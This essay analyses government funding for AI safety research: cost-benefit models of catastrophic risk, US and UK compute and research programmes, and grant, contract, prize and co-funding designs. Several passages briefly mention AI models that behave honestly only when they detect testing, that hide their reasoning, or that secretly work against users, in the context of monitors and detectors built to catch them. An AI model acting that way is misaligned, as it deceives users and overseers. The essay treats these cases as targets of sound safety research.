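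The model replaces this rough estimate with a choice between consuming now and improving the chance of survival. Let *y* be a person's income and *x* the amount spent per person on reducing the risk. Let *δ(x)* be the probability of catastrophe, which falls as spending rises, and *V* the value of the life that a survivor can look forward to. In simplified form, society chooses *x* to maximise

*u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × V*

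where *u* is the satisfaction people get from consuming what is left of their income. More spending lowers the first term and raises the second. If some spending is worthwhile, the best amount is the one at which

*−δ′(x) × V / u′(y − x) = 1*

Here *−δ′(x)* is the reduction in risk from spending one more dollar per person, and *V / u′(y − x)* is the value of a life in dollars. If a life is worth $10 million, society should keep spending as long as another dollar per person lowers the probability of catastrophe by at least one in ten million.

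For example, suppose spending the first $1,000 per person cuts the risk from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. That reduction is worth $10,000 to each person, ten times what it costs. If a second $1,000 cuts the risk by only another hundredth of a percentage point, that reduction is worth just $1,000, and society should stop there, having spent about 2 per cent of one year's GDP.

How much spending is justified depends on the size of the risk, how much spending reduces it, and the value placed on a life. Jones finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios and parameter combinations he considers. For the United States, 1 per cent would be about $300 billion a year. His calculation places no value on the welfare of future generations, so it doesn't rest on the disputed claim that people alive today owe them a great deal.

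Spending to prevent a catastrophe is justified only if it lowers the risk. If no available measure would do so, *δ′(x)* is zero and so is the best amount to spend, however likely the catastrophe. Someone who thinks safety research is useless should therefore oppose it, even if they think extinction quite probable. Research that reduces the danger cheaply should still have the support of people who think extinction very unlikely.

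Jones compares AI with Covid-19. He estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. Many experts believe that catastrophic risks from AI over the next decade are at least that large. The comparison shows that Americans have accepted costs on this scale before. It is weaker evidence that they should do so for AI, because Covid was already killing people and officials could count the deaths, while estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are expert opinions.

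This comparison counts reduced economic activity as what the country "spent" on Covid, so the revenue a developer gives up when it delays a risky model would also count as spending on AI safety. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Jones suggests a tax on AI chips to fund safety research, but he also discusses international controls like those on nuclear weapons. His 1 per cent of GDP therefore covers everything a country gives up to reduce the risk, and the part that should go to public research could be much smaller.

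Jones has since taken leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic. Platypus Economics points out that he wrote the paper before the move.

Using his value of $10 million per life in the break-even formula, a $10 billion programme breaks even if it saves 1,000 lives on average. For a catastrophe that would kill all 340 million people in the United States, the programme would have to lower the probability by only one in 340,000. Anyone who takes extinction seriously and thinks research can help would probably expect a programme to achieve that. But no one could check whether it had, and a dozen rival programmes could all claim the same reduction, so a funder could use the figure to defend a large budget but not to divide it among projects.

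### What governments spend now

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed doubling federal spending on non-defence AI research every year, to $16 billion by fiscal 2025 and $32 billion by fiscal 2026. *Innovation Lightbulb*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts actual spending in fiscal 2025 at roughly $3.3 billion, about a fifth of the proposed amount. Private investors spent far more on AI, putting in more than $109 billion in 2024.

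The commission wanted the funding to advance American leadership in AI, so the shortfall does not measure how much money safety research needs. Both the target and the $3.3 billion cover all kinds of AI research, including capability research.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* counts safety research funding at one agency, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic science in American universities. It sorts the agency's AI funding by topic. Robustness, which is how well a system copes with unusual or hostile inputs, receives about 6 per cent a year. Interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its outputs, receives about 2 per cent, as does fairness. The share for methods that protect the privacy of people whose data a model learns from rose from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent.

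Suppose the whole $3.3 billion followed the same pattern, although other agencies probably have different priorities. The total for safety research would then depend on how it was defined. It would be about $495 million if all four topics counted, $264 million without fairness and privacy, and $66 million if only research on understanding the inside of models counted.

This disagreement is about definitions as well as accounting. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) finds that "AI safety" means at least four different things in different communities, so reports and legislative proposals address different problems under the same name. Someone worried about discrimination in hiring and someone worried about extinction can agree that governments neglect safety but disagree about nearly every grant.

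Some differences between counts come from how analysts record the money. An analyst who adds up spending by topic may count a grant twice if it covers both robustness and privacy. One analyst may count a five-year award in full in its first year, while another counts a fifth of it each year. Spending by public bodies that test models is also hard to classify, because the same staff may run evaluations and do research. Counting UK AISI's entire £66 million budget gives a British total more than four times as large as counting only the roughly £15 million it is putting into grants. Charities also fund safety research, but Americans for Responsible Innovation describes charities' contribution as limited in size and scope.

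Critics of present spending sometimes compare it with Jones's result. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* claims a gap of more than a factor of 1,000. It summarises Jones's recommendation as between 1 and 8 per cent of GDP, or $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year for the United States. The dollar range does not match the percentages, since $1.5 trillion is about 5 per cent of GDP if $290 billion is 1 per cent. More importantly, the post compares all the spending Jones would justify on reducing the risk with only the current spending that is labelled AI safety. A fairer comparison would still show a very large gap, but the factor of 1,000 is too uncertain to guide a budget.

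### Whether the benefit is only a guess

Critics can fairly say that the share of losses a programme would prevent is a guess, and that the rest of the calculation makes it look more precise than it is. The 5 per cent in the first example was arbitrary. An advocate of a bigger budget could choose 10 per cent and an opponent 0.1 per cent, and neither could prove the other wrong.

A defender of break-even analysis would reply that governments have to guess anyway. A minister who refuses to fund the $10 billion programme has also judged its benefits, and the formula requires both sides to state their estimates. If they agree that losses will be around $500 billion a year, they disagree about the programme only if one thinks it will prevent more than 2 per cent of those losses and the other thinks it will prevent less. This question is narrower than whether safety research is important, and researchers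 can at least look for evidence on parts of it, for example by testing whether a new safeguard reduces successful attacks.

A government can also pay for a better estimate of a programme's benefits before it commits the full amount. Suppose losses will be $500 billion, and the $10 billion programme is equally likely to prevent 5 per cent or 0.5 per cent of them. It would then prevent either $25 billion of losses, for a net gain of $15 billion, or $2.5 billion, for a net loss of $7.5 billion. Funding it at once brings an average net gain of $3.75 billion. If a $200 million pilot could reveal which case was true, the government would fund the full programme only in the good case, and the average net gain would rise to $7.3 billion after paying for the pilot.

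Few pilots would be that informative. A pilot could show fairly quickly whether a method catches faults in software that companies use every day, and the savings from fewer faults would be easy to estimate. But it could not show whether the method would prevent a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. Waiting for the results is also risky if the danger is growing. Even so, the information from pilots is a good reason to follow Arrow's advice and start with many small projects.

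### Whether there are enough researchers

A shortage of researchers may also limit how much a government can usefully spend. Suppose one safety researcher costs $500,000 a year, including salary, support staff and computing time. A government that spent $10 billion in a year would need 20,000 researchers. If only 2,000 suitable people were available, most of the money would pay for weaker projects or displace private research, and the next billion dollars would achieve much less than the first. In Jones's model, *−δ′(x)* would fall quickly as spending rose, so the best amount to spend would be smaller.

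The supply of researchers can grow, though. Scholarships can draw students into the field, and specialists in computer security or software testing can move into it. This takes time, since a doctorate takes several years and new researchers need experienced ones to supervise them. A government that wanted to spend $10 billion could spread it over ten years, starting with training. It could also buy more computing time for the researchers it already had, although a team can supervise only so many experiments.

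There is some sign that people want to do this kind of work. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* reports that more than 3,700 people applied to its policy fellowship. But applicants are not necessarily qualified, and the fellowship is for people who develop policy. We can infer little from the number of applicants about how many people could design a new method of finding hidden faults in a model, and even less about how many could lead a laboratory.

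Both objections apply less to smaller programmes. The New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, proposes that the federal government coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in neuro-symbolic research for safety-critical uses. Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks, which learn from data, with explicit rules that engineers can inspect. The institute argues that the most versatile forms of machine learning are not becoming reliable enough for the most sensitive uses.

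The plan would cost an average of $300 million a year and, at $500,000 per researcher, would need about 600 people. If each year's research prevented 5 per cent of one year's AI losses, the plan would break even with losses of $6 billion, but if it prevented 0.5 per cent, losses would have to be $60 billion. Because the plan relies on a single technical approach, the lower percentage is more plausible than it would be for a varied programme of the same size.

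## Whether governments should fund AI research in general

Governments have a reason to fund much safety research because companies neglect it. Companies already fund capability research, so governments need a different reason to pay for it or for the computers it runs on. Supporters of public funding say that universities cannot afford the experiments companies run, and that some valuable uses of AI promise too little profit to attract private money. They also want scientists outside the companies to be able to check the companies' claims. Many governments also don't want to depend on foreign suppliers.

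### What universities cannot afford

Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, explain that no university can build a frontier model because computing costs too much. They cite Google, which built its first transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, for less than $1,000 in 2017, but used almost $200 million worth of computing for its Gemini Ultra model of 2023. In the same week of 2024, Princeton announced that it would buy 300 of Nvidia's H100s, then the leading chips for AI, and Meta announced that it would buy 350,000. Researchers have moved to industry because it has the chips. In 2011 new AI doctorate holders were as likely to enter universities as industry, but by 2020 nearly 70 per cent went to industry.

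Much useful research doesn't need a frontier model. A scientist can study how models store facts by examining an open-weight model that runs on a few chips. The cost of large models matters when a result might change with model size, for example when researchers want to know whether a safeguard that works on a small model still works on a large one.

Renting chips for a short project has also become harder. According to TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece*, rental prices for Nvidia's latest chips rose by nearly half in two months in 2026, and one large provider extended its minimum contracts from one year to three. The author works for io.net, a computing supplier, and so has a commercial interest.

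### Neglected uses and outside checks

Governments can fund AI research that companies have little reason to do, such as building a model for a disease that affects a few hundred children a year. According to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), one project will train models on hundreds of rare subtypes of childhood cancer. CSIS says research on interpretability, cybersecurity and privacy also offers any single company a limited short-term return. But the Genesis Mission includes drug discovery and chip design, where a successful firm could earn a great deal, so a lack of commercial incentive can't justify all of its funding.

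Public agencies funded AI before there was a market for it. CSIS points to the first AI program in the 1950s, the first chatbot in the 1960s and systems for medical diagnosis in the 1970s. This history shows that governments can support an idea for decades before it becomes profitable. It is weaker evidence for public funding today, because large companies now search for such ideas themselves.

Klyman and colleagues also think that academics with enough resources could be more neutral than companies in debates about the benefits and drawbacks of AI. But an outside team needs both computing time and access to the model to check a company's claim, and public money buys only the computing time. The team's independence also depends on who provides the computing. The private partners in the main American scheme include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to GovExec (2026). A researcher who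 relies on a company's donation has a reason to be less critical of that company's claims, which is an argument for publicly owned machines.

### Computers at home

Only 32 countries host specialised AI data centres, and American and Chinese firms operate more than 90 per cent of them, according to an Oxford University study cited by TechRadar. A government with its own machines can decide who uses them in an emergency. UK Research and Innovation, the main British research funder, reserves the right in its *AI open access call* (2026) to pause ordinary projects for "urgent national requirements".

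Owning public AI computers protects British scientists if a cloud company turns them away, but not if American firms stop selling chips to Britain. The country's largest public AI computer runs on Nvidia chips and another runs on Intel chips, according to a minister's April 2026 answer to Parliament, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government is also trying to reduce this dependence on American chips. In November 2026, two state investors joined a funding round of more than £500 million for Fractile, a British chip designer, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*.

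### The US National AI Research Resource

The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. It connects researchers and teachers with computing, data, models and training that federal agencies, universities and companies provide. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is turning it into a permanent service. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that NSF has awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run an operations centre with a partner in Texas.

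That is $7 million a year. The award pays for operations, management and coordination, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, and none of it buys computers. The resources researchers can use therefore depend on what agencies and more than 25 private partners choose to provide.

NSF says the pilot has supported over 800 research projects, and Bruch says it has supported about 900 research teams and educators. These counts show that people want the service, but they don't show what its users would have achieved without it. In its call for proposals, NSF made the new centre responsible for NAIRR's success metrics, so the organisation that runs the service will help decide how to judge it.

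NSF may soon have much less money. President Trump asked Congress to give it $4.0 billion for fiscal 2027, $4.8 billion less than in 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) sets aside $655 million of that for AI. AAU, the association of leading American research universities, finds that the request would substantially cut even programmes in priority areas such as AI.

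### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is a much larger American programme to speed up science with AI. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, and it began at the Department of Energy, which runs 17 national laboratories. On 22 July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 federal agencies, but did not break down the sum. The agencies are contributing datasets and research facilities as well as awards, and some of the money is for later years. The Department of Defense expects to commit more than $1.3 billion from fiscal 2027, according to the American Institute of Physics.

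The first 278 projects together receive roughly $300 million, far less than $5 billion. This estimate is based on AIP's report that the largest award, $60 million over three years, is about a fifth of their total funding. The other 277 average less than $1 million each. E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* reports that the department chose the 278 projects from over 5,000 applications, so about one in eighteen succeeded. The mission also has a shared platform that connects researchers with data, computing and AI tools.

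The project with the largest award, led by Idaho National Laboratory, aims to halve the time it takes to develop a nuclear reactor and the cost of running one, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026). An evaluator could check that target against ordinary reactor projects. The Genesis Mission's overall aim, to double America's research output, is harder to check because the number of scientific papers could double without any increase in useful knowledge, especially when AI can help write them.

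Some of the growth would come at the expense of other science. The 2027 budget request includes $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers at two national laboratories, according to R&D World, but AAU calculates that the request would cut funding for the Department of Energy's Office of Science by 13.5 per cent. The Department of Energy (2026) has also announced commitments of more than $800 million from non-federal partners in the mission's consortium.

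### The British AI Research Resource

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives researchers, small companies and public bodies free time on publicly owned supercomputers. The first stage used £250 million to fund Isambard-AI in Bristol, with about 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Dawn in Cambridge, with about 1,024 Intel chips. By November 2026 the government's *AI Research Resource* page listed Isambard-AI and a newer Cambridge machine, Zenith. Ministers plan to make the resource twenty times larger by 2030. They have budgeted £750 million for one new supercomputer, which should start work in early 2028 and offer a full service in 2029/30, according to DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026).

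In a call that closed in July 2026, each project could ask for between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI, but no cash. A GPU hour is one hour's use of a graphics processing unit, the kind of chip used to train most AI models. The maximum award equals 160 chips running nonstop for a year. The 350,000 chips that Meta said it would buy in 2024 could do the same work in four hours, ignoring differences between chips.

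*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes an official evaluation by the consultants London Economics. London Economics found that 43 universities were responsible for 414 projects, and that around two-fifths of all users credited the AI Research Resource with new products, services or other innovations. A companion study of British public spending on AI computing more broadly has a central estimate of £6 in benefits for every £1 spent.

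The survey is limited evidence because it asked people who had received free computing whether it had helped them. UKRI could get better evidence from the way it allocates computing time. After peer review, it sorts applications into three tiers, and it may choose among those in the middle tier partly at random. If it later compared the winners and losers of this lottery, it could estimate how much difference the computing made, since the two groups should otherwise be similar.

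London Economics found that supply met demand during the period it studied, but saw signs that capacity was beginning to limit use. Sovereign AI, the government's venture fund, also offers time on the machines to a few start-ups it considers strategically significant. According to TechRadar, start-ups applied for more than 67 million GPU hours in three months. Isambard-AI would supply only about 48 million in a year, even if all its chips ran continuously.

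### Publicly built models

Governments can also pay for the models themselves. NSF is spending $75 million, and Nvidia $77 million, on a project called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, leads the project, which will build fully open models for fields such as biology and materials science. "Fully open" usually means that the developers publish the training data and code as well as the model's parameters.

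Scientists can repeat an experiment years later on the same open model, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model that it offers only through its own servers. Together, the two partners are spending less than Google spent in 2023 on computing for Gemini Ultra alone, so the project is unlikely to produce a frontier model. It may not need to, because companies already release capable open-weight models for free. Many of them keep the training data secret, though, and researchers need that data to understand why a model behaves as it does.

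### Small sums and unnecessary subsidies

A sceptic could fairly say that public computing will always be too small to matter much. Salmon describes a second British study, in which the consultants Technopolis estimate that national programmes meet about 15 per cent of British demand for advanced computing. Users of those programmes were probably overrepresented in the survey, so the true share may be lower. Technopolis expects demand for AI computing to grow roughly thirtyfold by 2031, so the public share could shrink even if Britain makes its public resource twenty times larger by 2030.

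This objection is decisive only if the government aims to match the companies. Switzerland's national supercomputing centre had more than 10,000 H100s available to academics by 2024, according to Klyman and colleagues. That is a tiny number by Meta's standards, but enough for many experiments that no single university could afford. Britain has also given £60 million to AI laboratories at Oxford and University College London. In *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*, Saran (2026) describes this as a more grassroots approach by a country that cannot compete with big technology companies on cash and computing.

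Another worry is that the money goes to firms that don't need it. Of the 342 institutions in the first Genesis projects, 157 are companies. IBM leads one of the projects, though it is also giving the mission up to $50 million in access to quantum computers, according to GovCon Wire. Fractile's funding round valued the company at over £5 billion and attracted private investors including CapitalG and Lightspeed. Taxpayers will share in the profits if Fractile succeeds, but the company might have raised the whole amount from private investors.

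UKRI limits such subsidies by making companies pay part of the cost of each project. A small firm developing a product can receive computing worth at most 45 per cent of the project's cost, or 70 per cent if the work is at an earlier stage. For a £1 million development project, the firm could receive up to £450,000 of computing and would have to pay the other £550,000 itself. This discourages firms from asking for computing they don't value, but a firm that would have paid the full £1 million could still save £450,000 at public expense.

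### Whether public money speeds up dangerous progress

Public funding could also do harm if it makes general AI systems more capable sooner, because safety researchers would have less time to prepare. Suppose a programme costs $300 million, produces $1 billion in benefits, and brings forward a dangerous capability by a month. If losing that month raises the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by 0.01 percentage points, the expected harm is $500 million and the programme's net gain falls from $700 million to $200 million. If it raises the chance by 0.02 points, the programme has an expected net loss of $300 million. Nobody can measure such small changes in risk, so two officials could agree on everything else and still disagree about whether to fund the programme.

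The usual argument for subsidising research is that others can learn from the results. This argument is less reliable for AI research, because a published method for making AI more capable also helps careless developers and hostile states.

The claim that public budgets are too small to matter is hard to reconcile with the claim that they greatly speed up progress. A critic could answer that ideas matter more than machines, and even an idea that cost little to develop can spread to every laboratory. Klyman and colleagues say that academics invented nearly all of AI's core technologies. This seems too strong, since Google built the first transformer, but universities have produced ideas that companies later used on a huge scale. The worry about speeding up progress therefore applies most to research on new general methods of training AI, and much less to a model that predicts the properties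 of alloys.

Supporters sometimes reply that someone else would soon make the same discovery. If so, public funding adds little risk, but it also adds little benefit. An official who credits funding with the whole benefit of a discovery should therefore also count the whole risk.

### Funding safety and defence first

One response is to fund safety research and defensive technology ahead of capability research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the principle "differential technological development", which means trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. For example, the Genesis Mission includes work on detecting biological threats early and on predicting how living systems behave. Those predictions could help doctors, but they might also help someone design a pathogen. A government that followed Bostrom's principle would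 try to get the detection system working first, whereas the mission is pursuing both at once.

Reserving computing time is a simple way to favour safety research, because officials can count the hours. In October 2026 Nvidia pledged Britain $50 million of computing a year for five years for AI security research, including tests of AI agents, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. No time is reserved for safety research in the 2026 open call for Britain's public machines. The call's priority areas are AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology. Yet safer AI was one of the goals the government asked London Economics to assess, according to BidStats' *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource*. If UKRI reserved a tenth of the call's 8 million hours, safety researchers would have 800,000.

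Officials would still have to decide what counts as safety. Nvidia's donation will support BOLD, an Oxford-led programme developing ways for AI systems to learn, adapt and operate alongside people. A robot that adapts well to the people around it is less likely to hurt them, but it is also more capable.

Funders can judge a project by whether a developer with no interest in safety would want the result, rather than by its label. Such a developer would want a better method of learning from experience but have little use for a tool that detects when a model is hiding its reasoning. Reviewers will disagree about cases in between. A funder could still support those projects but delay publication or give the results to defenders first.

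### A "CERN for AI"

Klyman and colleagues cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as an example of what scientists can achieve when they share large and expensive equipment. A "CERN for AI" would be a single laboratory, funded by several governments, with enough computing to train very large models. It would employ its own researchers and give scientists from member countries access. The most modest version would mainly provide computing and open models for science, while another would work only on safety. The most ambitious version would be the only place allowed to build the most capable systems, and governments would need a treaty to hold companies and one another to that rule.

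A laboratory funded jointly by several governments could run experiments too large for any single national centre. If ten governments each contributed £750 million, the amount Britain has budgeted for its new supercomputer, the laboratory would have £7.5 billion. The members would also share the cost of knowledge that all of them could use.

The main objection to an AI laboratory modelled on CERN is that frontier AI has far more immediate military and commercial value than particle physics. CERN's members lose little when it publishes a discovery about a particle. Members of an AI laboratory would have to agree on who could copy its models, whether their companies could sell products based on them, and what would happen if a country left with the knowledge its staff had gained. Publishing everything would help hostile states and careless developers, but keeping the work secret would sacrifice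 much of the openness that makes CERN attractive as a model. The laboratory could also intensify competition by adding another frontier developer, unless its members restrained their own companies.

Allies can cooperate on a smaller scale without a new institution. In June 2026 the Department of Energy and Japan launched a $1 billion partnership under the Genesis Mission, according to GovCon Wire. If a laboratory included rivals, its members would find safety research the easiest to share, because each member is safer when the others use the results. But its researchers would need frontier models to study, and would have to get them from companies or train their own.

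## Ways of paying for safety research

The main ways a government can pay for safety research differ in who loses money when a project fails and who decides what to work on.

| Instrument | Who bears the risk of failure | Who picks the problem | Safety problems it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grant | The funder | Researchers, within a broad theme | New questions with no agreed method |
| Contract with milestones | The funder for work already paid for, the team for the rest | The funder | Tools that a team can build in clear stages |
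| Prize | The entrants | The funder sets the goal and entrants choose the method | Goals with a test that is hard to cheat |
| Promise to buy a result | The developer | The funder | Products that lack a certain buyer |
| Co-funding | All the partners | Whoever controls selection | Work that needs a company's models or a larger budget |
| State institute | Taxpayers | The institute's leaders | Work with confidential models or secret information |

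Suppose an attempt to build a detector for hidden reasoning in AI models costs £1 million and has a one-in-five chance of success. A funder that gives grants to five teams spends £5 million. If it offers a prize instead, the chance that at least one of the five succeeds is 67 per cent, so the prize must be about £7.4 million for each team to break even on average. The funder's expected cost is £5 million either way. But with a prize, the teams have to fund the work themselves first, which a small university group usually can't do.

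### Open grants

Arrow favoured funding many different projects in new fields. Alignment is a new field, and an open competition lets researchers propose such projects. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened its Alignment Project to applications on 30 July 2025, with a deadline of 10 September, according to its *How to apply*. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. Staff shortlisted 101 of them and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding.

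About one in thirteen applications succeeded. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and total £27 million, an average of about £450,000. The published timetable allowed one week for the first screening, which seems short for judging several hundred unconventional ideas.

The winning projects are varied. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them in ordinary language, so people can follow the reasoning. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could help control AI systems. Two Stanford researchers are testing a training method that should have more predictable results. An official listing problems to fund would probably not have thought of all these projects, though they are too recent to judge by their results.

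When the government announced the awards, it expected a second round to open in summer 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* described applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute still planned other academic grants. Such changes make researchers from other fields less likely to move into alignment, because they can't count on a second grant.

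NSF tried a similar approach earlier with Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which it ran with the charity Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The programme funded research on AI systems that could be shown to be safe by proof or experiment. NSF announced $10.9 million of awards in October 2023, and the second and last deadline in its call for proposals was in January 2024. Another round looks unlikely, given the president's proposed cuts to NSF's budget.

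Grants can also be much faster. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, Kraprayoon (2025) recommends NSF's EAGER and RAPID schemes for basic safety questions, and reports that more than 10 per cent of projects in an earlier scheme of this kind led to "transformative" results. Even if that figure is too high, a funder can accept many failures when each grant is small. Kraprayoon also recommends hiring researchers for fixed terms to choose the projects, at a cost of about $40 million a year including the grants.

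### Contracts with milestones

A funder that knows what it wants can pay for it in stages and stop if the work goes badly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched its Challenge Fund in March 2025, which awards grants but manages them much like contracts. According to AISI's *Grants*, teams receive between £50,000 and £200,000, normally in monthly arrears after they report on milestones. An AISI researcher helps shortlisted applicants develop their proposals. The staged payments protect taxpayers, but they also encourage applicants to promise only what they are sure they can deliver.

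ARIA, the British agency for high-risk research, gives each programme's director more freedom to change the programme's direction. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It supports formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precise specification. ARIA originally hoped to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under such proofs, and so persuade people that powerful systems should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

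ARIA changed the plan because AI had improved faster than it expected and an early international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, her programme thesis of May 2026. The agency moved £18 million from adapting AI models to building proof tools for AI agents to use. It also cancelled a planned second call for projects on physical systems and turned towards cybersecurity, but let existing projects finish, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

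Under a rigid contract, the public might have kept paying for specialised models that general-purpose AI had overtaken. But the change also meant that the public was funding something different. The first plan was meant to change how the world deploys powerful AI, while the current one mainly uses AI to make software and infrastructure harder to attack.

The new call offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team building verified defences, and £2 million to £3 million to a team that would attack them, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Paying for both is sensible because a proof covers only the weaknesses its specification describes, and an attacker can look for others. By 24 September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed some of the theory projects as closed and others as active, and the agency was accepting applications from defence teams on a rolling basis. ARIA reviews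 applications each quarter and may fund none.

Results from the earlier projects include preparatory work for real users. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. The team is now working with industrial partners to test AI tools. This is useful progress, but it doesn't yet show that formal verification makes an AI system safer in daily use.

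NIST put $20 million into two centres at the non-profit MITRE, one for manufacturing and one for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. Most of their work is about using AI, though they are sometimes counted as AI safety spending. In August 2026 NIST described both as two-year sprints and brought them into the Genesis Mission. The manufacturing centre aims to increase drone production capacity tenfold in that time. Officials can easily check that target, but reaching it would not show how to make AI reliable. The cybersecurity centre is closer to safety research, because its AI agents are meant to find and repair weaknesses in systems such as power grids.

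### Prizes and promises to buy

A prize can attract people the funder has never heard of, and the funder doesn't have to decide which method is best. But the funder must be able to recognise success. This is easier for a tool that finds known flaws in software than for a training method that makes models honest, because a model may behave honestly only when it detects that it is being tested. A larger prize also increases what an entrant can gain by exploiting a weak test.

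With an advance market commitment, a government promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if someone makes it to an agreed standard. Kraprayoon suggests this for goals with clear technical milestones, such as protecting the large computing clusters on which companies train AI. For example, a government could offer to buy £50 million of security equipment if the equipment prevented government hackers from stealing a model's parameters during a six-month test. Developers would bear the cost of failure, but a successful one would have a guaranteed customer. To fund the work, investors would have to believe that the next government would keep the promise.

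Purchase commitments and prizes do not suit the earliest research, because a result that helps others understand a problem may never become a product or win a contest. Kraprayoon therefore seems right to put fast grants first and purchase commitments later, once someone can specify what a finished product should do.

### Co-funding

The Alignment Project began with more than £15 million and reached £27 million as more partners joined. The partners include Canadian and Australian public bodies, charities, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and that it wants to support ideas from outside the leading laboratories.

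As with donated computing, applicants may hesitate to criticise a sponsor. Pooling the money helps, since no company pays for a particular project and UK AISI runs the selection. Companies have more control when they run the fund. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes more than $5 million in grants to 11 groups from a fund linked to the forum, an industry body. The fund asked for proposals on chosen topics such as biosecurity and the evaluation of AI agents. One grantee, Apollo Research, is building monitors to detect agents that secretly work against their users.

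A company can also contribute access to its models. Britain plans to spend £100 million on an AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The credits could give scientists more computing than they could otherwise afford. But they are worth less to the lab than cash, because it can't spend them on staff or another company's models.

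Charities can offer large sums without asking for a finished plan. Coefficient Giving has promised $160 million to Resolution, a new non-profit alignment laboratory. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the laboratory needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. These conditions limit Coefficient Giving's loss if Resolution can't find enough good researchers, but don't tie the money to a particular discovery.

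In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, Fox (2025) proposes that governments pool money in a Global Alignment Fund. Fox estimated that the world spent less than $400 million a year on alignment, and that 11 countries could raise this almost tenfold by adding 1 per cent of their public research budgets. The estimate was rough, and grants such as Resolution's have made it out of date. Fox also argues that well-funded research would be useful even if it failed, because politicians would learn that the problem may be too hard to solve in time.

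### Research inside a state institute

A state institute pays its researchers whether or not their projects succeed, so taxpayers bear all the risk. But its leaders can move staff to an urgent problem without writing a new call for proposals. A state institute also suits work on unreleased models or secret information, which a government may be unable to share with a university. UK AISI received £240 million from the government in 2025, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. These sums pay for testing as well as research.

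UK AISI can still lose the people it depends on. Part of Resolution's founding team came from the AISI group that ran the Alignment Project, including Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist. Resolution's charitable grant is more than four times the total for the Alignment Project. The public may benefit if Resolution publishes its work, but the government no longer decides what those researchers study.

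### Evidence from energy and medicine

No one has compared these ways of funding research for AI safety, so the best evidence comes from other fields. In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Sabrina Howell studied grants from the US Department of Energy to small firms. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition and funded as many of the top-ranked firms as the budget allowed. Firms just above and just below the cut-off should be similar, so later differences between them are probably due to the grant.

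Howell found that a first grant of about $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital from 10 to 19 per cent. That is about one extra firm with venture capital for every 11 grants, which together cost roughly $1.7 million. The first grant also increased patents and revenue, but later grants of up to $1 million had much less effect. She concludes that the first grant helps by paying for a prototype, which shows investors whether the technology works.

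This is good evidence for giving small early grants to start-ups that make monitoring or security tools. It is weaker evidence about how to fund research that has no customers. An academic who discovers a new way that models can deceive people has done useful work, but no investor will pay for the next stage, so a government that stopped after the first grant might waste what it had learned.

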